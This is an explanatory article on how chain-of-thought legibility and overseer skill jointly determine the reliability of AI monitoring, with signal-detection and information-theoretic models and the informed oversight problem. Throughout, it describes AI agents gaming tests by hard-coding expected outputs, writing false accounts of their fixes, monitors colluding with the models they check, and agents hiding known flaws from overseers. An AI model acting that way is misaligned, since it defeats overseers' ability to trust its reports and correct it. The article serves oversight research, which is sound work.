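# How a model's legibility and its overseer's skill together determine whether AI oversight can be relied on

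## How AI oversight works and how its reliability is measured

In AI oversight, an overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, checks an AI system's work and can raise an alarm or step in. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into audits before a model's release, monitoring while the model works, and investigation after an incident. In each case, the overseer catches a fault only if the system has left readable evidence of it and the overseer can recognise what that evidence shows.

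Suppose a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code on its own, is asked to fix a billing program that miscalculates late fees. The project's tests check five invoices. The agent cannot find the general rule, so it writes a lookup table that returns the amounts the tests expect for those five invoice numbers. Every test passes, but the program still miscalculates late fees on other invoices.

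This example is invented, but *The Verification Horizon* (2026) documents the same behaviour, which it calls "visible-test overfitting". In one case, involving a date-handling library, the agent remarked that the tests "expect calendar math" and wrote its logic to match them.

Four overseers review the late-fee patch. A novice who sees only the tidy code and five passing tests approves it. An expert with the same view has a fair chance of catching the fault. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, lists what such an expert looks for: constants that match the tests' expected values, or conditions that check for the exact inputs the tests use. The expert can also change an input slightly and see the patch return a wrong answer.

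The other two overseers, one novice and one expert, also get the agent's reasoning that led to the patch. If it includes "let me just make the test pass", one of *TestJack*'s examples, the novice hardly needs expertise. Models have often been this explicit. For example, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, cite reasoning that includes "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". But if the agent wrote "key the table on the fixture IDs and return the snapshot totals", the novice could follow the words and still miss their significance, while the expert would need only a few seconds to judge the patch. In this case, the wording alone determines whether readable evidence replaces expertise or helps only people who already have it.

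### What an overseer can examine

An agent's output is the easiest thing to check but often the least informative, because a hard-coded patch can pass the same tests as a real fix. *hacktrace* (2026) trains a monitor to detect such shortcuts, on the premise that detection requires evidence of how the agent reached its apparent success. Some of that evidence is in the agent's actions, such as the files it opened, the commands it ran, and the tests it edited.

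Overseers can learn more from the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful content there. The first applies to transformers, the design behind nearly all frontier models when they wrote. Information moves through a transformer's layers in one direction, and only the written text can carry it from a later layer back to an earlier one, so a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the text. The second reason is that models tend to think out loud even when they do not have to. This reason is weaker because the tendency can change. Neither reason implies that the text is complete, and the first has lost some force since 2025. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks its GPT-6 Astra model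 can do with no chain of thought "is greatly expanded".

Many overseers read a summary instead of the raw text. A summary is easier to read but may leave out the one line that mattered. In one report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' own reasoning. Davies and Bearman suggest this was probably because readers could not follow the original. Anyone who relies on such an interpretation also relies on whoever or whatever produced it to be accurate.

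Finally, an overseer can examine the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it computes. Nobody can read these directly, so the overseer needs an interpretability tool to turn them into something readable. One of the simplest is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal traffic that starts with probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

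### Who oversees

The user is the most readily available overseer, but often not the intended one. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) separates the person who operates a system from the personnel whose job is to limit its risks. Among those personnel, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is right, from oversight experts, who are trained in how AI systems fail.

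*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hospital example of AI oversight. An AI tool flags possible bleeding on head scans, and a radiologist reviews the flags. At a higher level, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the tool performs.

The overseer of an AI agent is now usually a monitor, meaning another AI system. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, outside organisations and governments all use monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that monitors are the main oversight of agents working inside AI developers, and that developers often build the monitors from their own internal models. A monitor may read actions, chain of thought or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence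 & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). People now act mostly as assisted overseers, who read what a monitor has flagged and decide what to do about it.

### Legibility, coverage and faithfulness

Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow the evidence a system leaves. Coverage is the share of the reasoning behind an output that the visible evidence contains. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use an AI model to score each from 0 to 4. Their example is a question in English about a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A full derivation in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. The line "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage, because the steps that lead to 25 are missing.

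A model's visible reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output. Davies and Bearman describe three ways it can fail to be faithful. The model may choose an answer first and write the justification afterwards. It may need to write the text to compute its answer, even though the words do not describe the computation. Or it may encode its real reasoning in patterns an ordinary reader cannot see. Different tests probe for each failure, and no single test catches all three. Emmons and colleagues do not score faithfulness because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare the text against it.

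A text can have any one of these properties without the other two:

- **Legibility alone.** The late-fee agent writes "I corrected the interest formula". Anyone can read the sentence. It is untrue, and the lookup table appears nowhere in it.
- **Coverage alone.** Suppose the model that answered in German knew the 3-4-5 triangle by heart. Every step needed to reach 5 is on the page, the English reader can follow none of it, and none of it produced the answer. (Coverage scores count the steps a reader would need, since the steps the model really took are out of sight. Emmons and colleagues score only hard problems partly for this reason: on easy ones the text may be an afterthought.)
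- **Faithfulness alone.** The late-fee agent writes "exp→lit t1-5", its shorthand for turning the expected values of tests one to five into literal constants. The note is accurate, but few people could decode it, and it omits the agent's failed search for the rule.

Both scores also assume a particular reader. For legibility, Emmons and colleagues imagine an unaided person with the language abilities of the user who asked the question, and for coverage they imagine someone with that user's expertise who adds no substantial reasoning. A reader who knows Pythagoras's theorem can supply the missing half of the "sqrt(25)" answer without noticing the gap. The same text is therefore more legible and more complete to a more skilled reader. To separate the effects of the evidence in the text and the reader's skill, a researcher has to hold one fixed while changing the other.

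### Overseer skill

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which the relevant cues must be available and the overseer must notice and interpret them correctly. Noticing and interpreting the cues depend on the overseer's skill, which has at least three parts.

Knowledge of the task lets a bookkeeper say what the fee on the sixth invoice should be. Knowledge of how AI systems fail leads an engineer who has seen agents game tests to look for a lookup table. A third skill is using the tools, which includes rerunning the program with altered inputs, searching a very long log, and knowing how far to trust a probe's score. Different people often have these skills. The bookkeeper may be unable to read the code, for example, while the engineer may not know that the fee compounds monthly.

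A developer can write some of this knowledge into an AI monitor's instructions. The monitor in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) received explicit criteria for test-gaming, including whether the writer of the reasoning planned to hard-code outputs for the given inputs. Such instructions are an easy way to supply knowledge of a failure that someone has already seen, but they help much less with a new one.

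A skilled overseer may still lack good faith or independence. *Secure human oversight of AI* considers the extreme case of a malicious person hired as an overseer, and Davies and Bearman warn that a capable monitor may collude with the model it checks or be swayed by a biased argument in the reasoning it reads. Oversight can therefore fail at separate points. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes cases where the text is unfaithful from cases where the text is faithful but the monitor flags too much or too little.

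Monitorability, which combines the model's legibility and the overseer's skill, is how well a given overseer can detect a property of a system's behaviour from the evidence the system leaves. Published definitions tend to be vague about the overseer. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) refers to the degree to which "we can tell" what a system is doing, which depends heavily on who "we" are. Emmons and colleagues chose an unaided human as the overseer and call the result a lower bound, since a more capable reader might follow text that this person cannot.

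### Measures of reliability

Sensitivity is the share of real faults that an overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the overseer flags. Neither means much alone, because an overseer who flags everything has perfect sensitivity and one who flags nothing has no false alarms. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and the share of sound cases passed. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, the same as flagging everything or flagging nothing. Plain accuracy is misleading when faults are rare. If one action in a thousand is bad, an overseer who never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time.

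Rare faults cause a second difficulty, which balanced accuracy does not show. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are bad, and the overseer has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate. Balanced accuracy is 0.945, which looks excellent. The overseer catches 90 of the bad actions and also flags 1% of the 99,900 sound ones, which is 999. That makes 1,089 alarms, of which 90, or about 8%, are real. In general, with base rate b (the share of actions that are bad), sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f:

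share of alarms that are real = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of alarms that are correct only to about 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 47%. If the same overseer were tested on a set in which half the cases are bad, 99% of its alarms would be correct, so a good result on such a set is a poor guide to how many false alarms a reviewer will face in practice. Balanced accuracy also fails to distinguish this overseer from one with 99% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate. Both score 0.945, but the second would raise 10,089 alarms to catch 99 bad actions.

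Whether it is tolerable for only 8% of alarms to be real depends on how much work each alarm creates. Korbak and colleagues note that a high false-alarm rate can be acceptable where the developer can easily have the model try again. If a person spends ten minutes on each alarm, 1,089 alarms take about 180 hours. A second check reduces the false alarms, which is one argument for using layers of oversight. Another overseer with the same two rates, looking only at the 1,089 flagged actions, would flag 81 real faults and about 10 false ones, but the two together would miss 19 bad actions instead of 10. This assumes the two overseers err independently, which is doubtful if both read the same misleading chain of thought. The figures also describe only ordinary faults. Korbak and colleagues suspect that most of the risk arises when a person or a model is trying to evade the monitor, and sensitivity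 may be far lower then.

### Complements, substitutes or neither

Legibility and skill are complements if improving one raises the gain from improving the other, and substitutes if it lowers that gain. If the gain stays the same they are neither, and each simply adds its own share. The late-fee case could go any of these ways. With invented figures for the balanced accuracy of its four overseers:

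| Pattern | Novice without reasoning | Novice with reasoning | Expert without reasoning | Expert with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Substitutes | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

In the first row, reasoning text adds 0.05 for the novice and 0.20 for the expert, so publishing it without training anyone would mostly be wasted effort. In the second row, it adds 0.30 for the novice and 0.05 for the expert, so a company short of experts could improve its oversight considerably by using readable models.

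Most measurements cover overseers at only one level of skill. Developers increasingly report uplift, the gain in an overseer's performance when a tool or a piece of evidence is added. Davies and Bearman recommend testing a monitor with actions only, with chain of thought only, and with everything, which measures how much the text helps that one monitor. A reader who knows that an expert's uplift is 0.10 still can't tell whether a novice's would be smaller, larger or the same. Changes over time are also ambiguous because, as Davies and Bearman note, uplift can shrink either because the text has become less useful or because monitors have become better at judging actions alone. A reader can't safely compare novices in one study with experts in another when the tasks, the faults and the overseers' readiness to raise an alarm all differ. A direct comparison requires testing both novices and experts,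 with and without the added tool or evidence, on comparable cases.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) varied both what a weak monitor could read and how much computation it could spend thinking. Access to the chain of thought improved detection and increased the gain from extra thinking. This fits the idea that legibility and overseer skill are complements, at least for the kind of skill that comes from more thinking time rather than more knowledge.

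Even with a full set of four results, whether legibility and skill appear to interact can depend on the scale used. Suppose reasoning text cuts a novice's misses from 50 in 100 faults to 10, and an expert's from 10 to 2. The novice catches 40 more faults and the expert 8 more, which looks like substitution. But both overseers' misses fall to a fifth of what they were, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. An expert who already catches nearly everything has little room to improve, so a test that is too easy will tend to make legibility and skill look like substitutes whatever their real relation.

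## Formal models of what a given reader can learn from a given explanation

Information theory and signal detection theory help explain why better evidence sometimes requires a skilled overseer and sometimes removes the need for one. Information theory describes the limits on what a reader can learn from a text. Signal detection theory describes how someone with imperfect evidence decides whether to raise an alarm.

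### The most that reasoning can add

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* models an AI system's work with four variables. X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought, O is the output, and Y is the property the overseer wants to detect. For the late-fee agent, X is the request with the code and tests, Z is the agent's reasoning, O is the patch, and Y is whether the patch hard-codes the expected amounts.

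The prompt influences the reasoning, and the prompt and reasoning together influence the output. Y then depends only on the prompt and the output. This works for hard-coding, which an overseer can define by what the patch contains, but not for questions about motive, such as whether the agent knew it was cheating, because two agents could write the same patch for different reasons.

Now imagine an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning but not the patch. It knows how likely the agent is to write each possible patch after that reasoning, and it judges every patch correctly. From this it works out the probability of hard-coding and gives the likelier verdict. A second ideal monitor does the same from the prompt alone. The difference between their accuracies, δ, is the uplift from reading the reasoning, and it obeys

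0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y;Z|X))

I(Y;Z|X) is the conditional mutual information between the property and the reasoning, the average amount by which reading Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X. The formula measures it in nats, and a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats, or one bit. If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats about hard-coding, the uplift is at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points. A monitor that is right 60% of the time from the prompt alone could then be right at most 80% of the time with the reasoning.

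The proof takes three steps. An ideal monitor's chance of being right equals the probability of the likelier verdict, which changes by at most the total change in all the verdicts' probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits that total to the square root of twice the information gained from a given piece of reasoning. Averaging over all the reasoning the agent might write gives the bound.

The bound is loose. Suppose half of all patches are hard-coded, and the reasoning contains a faint hint that moves the probability to either 60% or 40%. This hint carries almost exactly 0.02 nats of information. A monitor that follows it is right 60% of the time instead of 50%, a gain of 10 points, while the bound allows a gain of 20. No hint with that much information can do better, because the probability of any one verdict can change by at most half of the total change across all verdicts, which tightens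 the bound to √(I(Y;Z|X)/2).

High accuracy requires far more information than moderate accuracy. For a property that is present half the time, the reasoning must carry at least 0.119 bits of information about it for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90%, and 0.919 bits for 99%, according to the paper's calculations. One bit would be enough for 100% accuracy.

Plain accuracy also greatly understates the value of reasoning when faults are rare. If one patch in a thousand is bad, a reader who passes every patch is already 99.9% accurate, so the uplift can't exceed 0.1 percentage points even if the reasoning reveals every fault.

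### Why informative reasoning is not enough

Reasoning can tell a reader a great deal about the output and nothing about the fault. The model expresses this as a sum:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The left side is everything the reasoning reveals about the output. The first term on the right is the part that bears on the monitored property, and the second is the rest. Suppose the late-fee agent writes three paragraphs about function names, file layout and error messages. A reader could predict much of the patch's text from those paragraphs without learning anything about whether the amounts came from a formula or from the tests. The second term would be large and the first would be zero.

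Neither term can be negative, so if the total is zero, the relevant part is zero too and the reasoning can't help. Informative reasoning is therefore necessary for uplift but not sufficient. The paper's training experiments reward models for raising the total, which usually but not necessarily raises the relevant part.

This weakens the argument that a model whose reasoning has to pass through the text must reveal what it is doing. Such text must carry information about the output, but not necessarily about what the overseer is worried about.

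In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested the point on medical diagnosis. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, patient records with 22 clinical attributes and asked it to pick one of ten thyroid conditions. They kept the cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning first. Then they deleted one attribute from the record and sampled the model's answers again, at least a thousand times. If the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 40%, for example, at least a fifth of the original correct answers must have depended on that attribute.

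By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, yet the written reasoning almost never used either one. The researchers also left the reasoning unchanged and added the attribute only once the model had settled on its answer, which reproduced only about 7% of the effect of sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence had apparently passed through the reasoning without being mentioned in it.

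The experiment falls slightly outside the four-variable model because it concerns what influenced an answer, which is a fact about the process, not the output. It also tested only harmless attributes, in models of at most 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues suspect that reasoning becomes monitorable when the model must devote many consecutive steps mainly to the monitored property. If so, a scheme that takes pages to work out would be easier to detect than a bias that slightly affects each step.

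### How a real monitor falls short

A real monitor can make errors in two tasks that the ideal monitor does perfectly. It must work out from the reasoning what the agent will produce, and it must judge whether such an output has the property in question. The paper calls error in the first task the information gap and error in the second the elicitation error.

Suppose two overseers approve a bad patch that was accurately described as "key the table on the fixture IDs and return the snapshot totals." The first, a novice, expects an ordinary settings table and so has an information gap. The second correctly expects a lookup table of test answers but considers it a sensible way to speed up the program, which is an elicitation error.

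The model measures both errors by the average penalty for using the wrong probabilities, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Together they limit how far the real monitor's accuracy can fall below that of the ideal monitor:

shortfall in accuracy ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

The information gap and elicitation error have different remedies. To reduce the information gap, a developer can choose a monitor that is good at predicting this particular agent, or train the monitor on examples of the agent's prompts, reasoning and outputs. Using a copy of the agent as the monitor eliminates the gap, because the copy has the same output probabilities. This could help if the agent reasons in a private code, although a copy may also be more willing to collude. To reduce elicitation error, the developer can use a more capable monitor, give it more time to think, define the fault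 more clearly, or find a better way to elicit a judgement the monitor is able to make.

Coverage affects how much relevant information the text contains. Legibility and the overseer's skill at reading that kind of text both affect the information gap. The overseer's knowledge of the task and of how AI systems fail mostly affects the elicitation error. Training an overseer may therefore reduce either the information gap or the elicitation error, while a clearer explanation does little for an overseer who can't judge the thing explained.

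The paper predicts that elicitation error will dominate with current language models, because they are still poor at hiding useful reasoning in coded text. A result from Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, fits this prediction. They asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. Each juror saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, so it did not have to guess the output.

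The jury still did badly. On 59 analyses by one model, it chose the right grade out of three 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Across the three models tested, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. The jury unanimously accepted one analysis that claimed hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory for a piece of text. Two human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. The humans agreed with each other moderately well across the test, so the material did support a judgement that the jury failed to make, and adding more reasoning text seems unlikely to have fixed that.

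It is tempting to read the shortfall formula as proof that improvements reinforce each other. Suppose both errors are 0.02 nats. The largest possible shortfall is then about 28 points. Removing one error lowers it to 20, a drop of 8, and removing the other lowers it to zero, a drop of 20. The second improvement appears to be worth more because of the first. But these are upper bounds on the shortfall. A real monitor with both errors might be only 3 points below the ideal, and fixing either one alone might recover all 3 or none of them. **The bounds show what can limit an overseer, and they don't prove that improvements in legibility and skill multiply.**

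### When the value of a text depends on who reads it

Most overseers of a coding agent can see the patch as well as the reasoning. In the four-variable model, the prompt and the output together determine Y, so an ideal overseer, who can extract everything from them, learns nothing more about Y from the reasoning. Such an overseer would recognise the lookup table from the code alone.

An ideal overseer who sees only the output also does at least as well as one who sees only the reasoning. The advantage is largest when the reasoning leaves important choices open. The paper's example is an agent that describes a correct recursive algorithm but then writes code that passes a large matrix in a way that makes the program run out of memory.

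For properties that the output settles, reasoning text therefore helps an overseer who already has the output only because real overseers are limited. The gain from reading it must shrink to zero as the overseer approaches perfect skill, which suggests that skill can substitute for legible reasoning at the top of the skill range. This may not hold lower down, where a beginner might gain less from the same text than someone with a little training.

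Ordinary mutual information can't describe these differences because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with intercepted messages in code. By this measure, the encrypted messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted ones, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, even though they are useless to an analyst without the key.

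Their alternative starts from the set of prediction rules available to a given kind of reader, which they call V. The reader assigns a probability to each possible answer and pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. Usable information is the reduction in the lowest average penalty that the reader can achieve:

usable information = lowest average penalty without the text − lowest average penalty with the text

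If V contains every possible rule, the result is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the same text can provide different amounts of information to different readers.

Suppose the agent's note reads "exp→lit t1-5", half of all patches are hard-coded, notes of this kind are accurate 90% of the time, and neither the novice nor the expert can see the patch. The expert can decode the note, so they assign a 90% probability to what it implies and gain 0.53 bits of usable information, while the novice gains none. If someone rewrites the note as "I copied the expected values of tests one to five into the code", the novice also gains 0.53 bits without needing the expert's skill, and the expert learns nothing more than before. The plain version would still have been more useful to the expert than to the novice if understanding it had required knowledge of, say, how late fees compound.

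This example also shows why processing a text can create usable information. In ordinary information theory, processing cannot add information about the answer, a rule called the data processing inequality. Usable information does not follow this rule, since decrypting a message or translating shorthand makes more information available to a limited reader. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* uses this to explain how a monitor that reads only the reasoning can outperform one that reads only the output. The reasoning may state explicitly something that is present in the code but hard to extract from it. The advantage is guaranteed only if the difference in usable information is large enough to outweigh the errors the two monitors make in using their information.

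The definition assumes that the reader can ignore the text whenever ignoring it would be better, a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. This ensures that a text never has negative value on average, though it can still do harm in a single case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that when the measure is applied to individual cases, a negative value means that the predictor would have done better without the input. A person may also be unable to ignore a confident explanation after reading it, in which case the assumption fails. The definition also uses the best prediction rule in V, which an actual overseer may never find. High usable information for "trained engineers" therefore indicates only what some trained engineer could do with the text.

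Usable information also does not specify when the reader should act. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025), which applies the idea to imaging, treats this as an advantage because the measure can be used to compare images without fixing a decision rule. An overseer, however, eventually has to decide how much suspicion is enough to act on.

### Telling faults apart and being ready to report them

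Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a framework for this decision. The theory distinguishes between how well a person can tell faulty outputs from sound ones and how readily they report a fault on given evidence. Psychologists usually call this ability "sensitivity", but in AI oversight that word already means the share of real faults flagged, so "discriminability" is less confusing. The readiness to report a fault is called response bias, and the point at which a person starts to report faults is called the criterion.

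In the standard version, every case gives the overseer an impression of how suspicious it is. Sound cases produce a bell curve of impressions, and faulty cases produce another bell curve further along the same scale. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The overseer raises an alarm whenever an impression passes the criterion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the usual formulas, where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve:

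d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive criterion means the overseer is reluctant to raise an alarm, and a negative one means it raises alarms readily. The overseer with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate and the one with 99% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate both have a d′ of 3.61, so they are equally good at telling bad actions from sound ones. Their criteria are 0.52 and −0.52 respectively, and an instruction to raise alarms more readily could in principle turn the first overseer into the second. If a study counted only the faults caught, that instruction would appear to improve the overseer.

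The best criterion depends on how common faults are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If one action in a thousand is bad and missing it is a hundred times as harmful as a false alarm, the overseer should flag an action when the evidence is at least about ten times as likely to come from a bad action as from a sound one. The criterion should also change when an automated system has already checked the action. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) models a person working with an alarm system this way, with a separate d′ for each and two criteria for the person, one for when the alarm sounds and one for when it doesn't.

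When one action in a thousand is bad, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 11 false alarms for every real one, and passes about 9,900 sound actions for every bad one. If letting a bad action through is about a hundred times as harmful as blocking a sound one, a human reviewer should uphold an alarm even when their own evidence somewhat favours the action being sound. They should overrule a silent monitor only on evidence that is about a hundred times as likely if the action is bad as if it is sound. This assumes that the reviewer and the monitor make independent mistakes.

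Langer and colleagues want the framework to cover unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. This requires first choosing a standard of fairness, because otherwise nobody can say which alarms are correct. They argue that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both discriminability and response bias. Legibility would count as a feature of the system, and expertise as a feature of the person. A clear explanation might help an overseer see a fault, or it might only make the overseer more suspicious or more trusting, without changing how well they can tell faulty outputs from sound ones.

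In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found something close to the second case when they had five language models act as overseers, checking restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. Half of the recommendations broke one criterion, and the screen always showed a customer review that revealed the error. The researchers varied the level of detail in an accompanying account of the assistant's checking. They wrote these accounts from templates, so longer ones added claims of diligence but no new evidence.

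| Account shown | Errors caught | Sound recommendations rejected | Accuracy | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 0.80 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed walkthrough | 100% | 60% | 0.70 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a specific claim to have verified the criterion at issue | 100% | 60% | 0.70 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

These figures pool the five overseers in the condition where the reviews did not state which restaurant they described. Accuracy fell by 10 points, although the overseers still caught nearly every error. They became more likely to reject, especially the three open-weight models, while the two Claude models changed little. Labelling each review with its restaurant considerably reduced wrongful rejections but did not remove the effect in the susceptible models. The small changes in d′ are weak evidence because,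 when overseers catch almost every error, the estimate depends heavily on the adjustment for scores of 100%.

Chen and colleagues also quantify the trade-off. For 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad, overseers without an account miss 7 errors and reject 195 sound recommendations. With the detailed account, they miss no errors but reject 300 sound recommendations. The detailed account is therefore worth adding only if missing an error is at least fifteen times as bad as rejecting a sound recommendation. Li and colleagues had a related problem with their security jury, which had been too lenient. When they gave it a stricter rubric, it marked almost no analysis as correct.

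A test of overseers therefore needs sound cases that look suspicious as well as faults that look innocent. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends including true but surprising statements along with the errors.

### Two worked illustrations

The simplest models of the interaction leave out false alarms and describe only how often an overseer catches a real fault. Both models below use invented numbers.

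In Illustration 1, the overseer needs a clue to the fault and the skill to recognise that clue. A clue is present with probability c. If it is present, the overseer recognises it with probability s, so the chance of detection is c × s.

In Illustration 2, either a clear explanation or the overseer's own knowledge is enough to detect a fault. The explanation reveals the fault with probability e, and the overseer would spot it unaided with probability k. The overseer misses the fault only when both fail, so if the two are independent, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − e)(1 − k).

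In both, the evidence starts at 0.5 and improves to 0.9, and the overseer's skill starts at 0.4 and improves to 0.8.

| Detection formula | At the start | Better evidence only | More skill only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c × s | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1 − (1 − e)(1 − k) | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

In the first illustration, better evidence adds 0.16 for the less skilled overseer and 0.32 for the more skilled one, so evidence and skill are complements. In the second, it adds 0.24 for the less skilled overseer and 0.08 for the more skilled one, so they are substitutes. In general, each added unit of evidence adds s in the first case, which rises with skill, and 1 − k in the second, which falls with skill. These results apply to the number of faults caught. On a ratio scale, the first interaction disappears, because better evidence multiplies detections by 1.8 at either level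 of skill.

Tasks resemble the first illustration when the overseer can't judge the output directly and the evidence takes expertise to interpret. Examples include a technical remark buried in a long agent log, or "key the table on the fixture IDs" for a reviewer who never sees the code. The formula also shows where effort would be wasted. In the thyroid experiment, the clue was almost never in the text, so c was near zero and a better reader would have gained almost nothing. The security jury had all the material it needed, so the problem was s.

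The second illustration fits tasks where anyone who knows the subject can see a fault in the output, and where the explanation may also state the fault plainly. The late-fee patch is such a task when the agent writes "let me just make the test pass". The restaurant recommendations are another example, but the overseers there already caught about 99% of errors without any account of the assistant's checking, so an explanation could add almost nothing.

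In many tasks, legibility and skill are both complements and substitutes, because an expert is better at reading clues and also at spotting faults without them. Suppose a novice recognises 40% of clues and spots 10% of faults unaided, while an expert manages 80% and 60%. If clues become available in 90% of cases instead of 50%, and the two routes to detection are independent, the novice's detection rate rises by 0.14, from 0.28 to 0.42, and the expert's by 0.13, from 0.76 to 0.89. An experimenter would probably report no interaction, although strong complementary and substitution effects had nearly cancelled out.

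The formulas leave out several things that can change the result. Each needs a matching formula for false alarms before it can rank overseers.

They also ignore misplaced trust. In the second illustration, adding an explanation can never push detection below k, much as a text does no harm on average to a reader who is free to ignore it. But suppose the agent falsely writes "I corrected the interest formula", and a quarter of the overseers who would have found the lookup table therefore don't look. If k is 0.8, detection falls to 0.6, and extra skill protects an overseer only if it includes the habit of checking.

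Finally, the factors may depend on each other. If a developer gets an agent to leave more clues, the new ones may be harder to recognise. If c rises from 0.5 to 0.9 but the less skilled overseer recognises only 20% of the added clues, detection rises from 0.20 to 0.28 instead of 0.36. In the second illustration, explanations may be clearest for the faults that a knowledgeable person would have found anyway. With complete overlap, detection equals the larger of e and k. If an explanation reveals 90% of faults, raising the overseer's knowledge from 0.4 to 0.8 then adds nothing, and the remaining 10% go undetected.

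## Formal models of overseers weaker than the system they check

An overseer who is very good at judging a kind of work can still approve a bad example if the system that produced it has information the overseer lacks. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the informed oversight problem.

### The informed oversight problem

In one of Christiano's examples, an agent is asked to create original art but could copy an obscure painting instead. Even an overseer that is a better artist and critic than the agent will rate the copy highly if it has never seen the original. The agent needs to know only one painting to make the copy, while the overseer might have to search through every existing painting to find the source.

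A more able overseer would search faster, but the overseer's main problem is that it lacks a single fact. Training on the overseer's ratings makes this problem worse because it rewards the agent for outputs whose flaws only the agent knows about.

Christiano has also used the example of an agent that defends a computer system from attackers, where more may be at stake than in judging whether a painting is original. Suppose this agent closes nine security holes and knowingly leaves a tenth open. An overseer who reads an accurate list of the nine repairs has no reason to object.

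An obvious remedy, described in the encyclopedia entry *informed oversight*, is to let the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its action. The overseer could then use everything the agent knows when rating the action. But it would have to understand something about how the agent's mind is built, so access to the internals helps little if the overseer can't interpret them.

Christiano requires the overseer to know only what facts the system knows, which may be much easier than working out every step of its computation. His example is linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data. It saves a person a great deal of work but probably doesn't know anything about the data that the person doesn't. Christiano would also use access to a system's internals to find the conditions under which it would behave differently. He doubts that the solution to either problem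 has to look like what researchers normally call transparency.

Another possible remedy is to reward the agent for explaining itself. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses Christiano's proposal to train an agent on the sum of the overseer's rating and a measure of how informative the agent's explanation is. The incentive fails when an informative explanation would lower the rating by more than the bonus for giving it. Suppose a copied painting gets a rating of 8 with no explanation and 2 if the agent admits to copying it, and an informative explanation earns a bonus of 3. The agent would then score 5 by admitting it and 8 by staying quiet. Admitting the worst faults lowers the rating most, so it would need the largest bonus.

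### Oversight as a game between rated players

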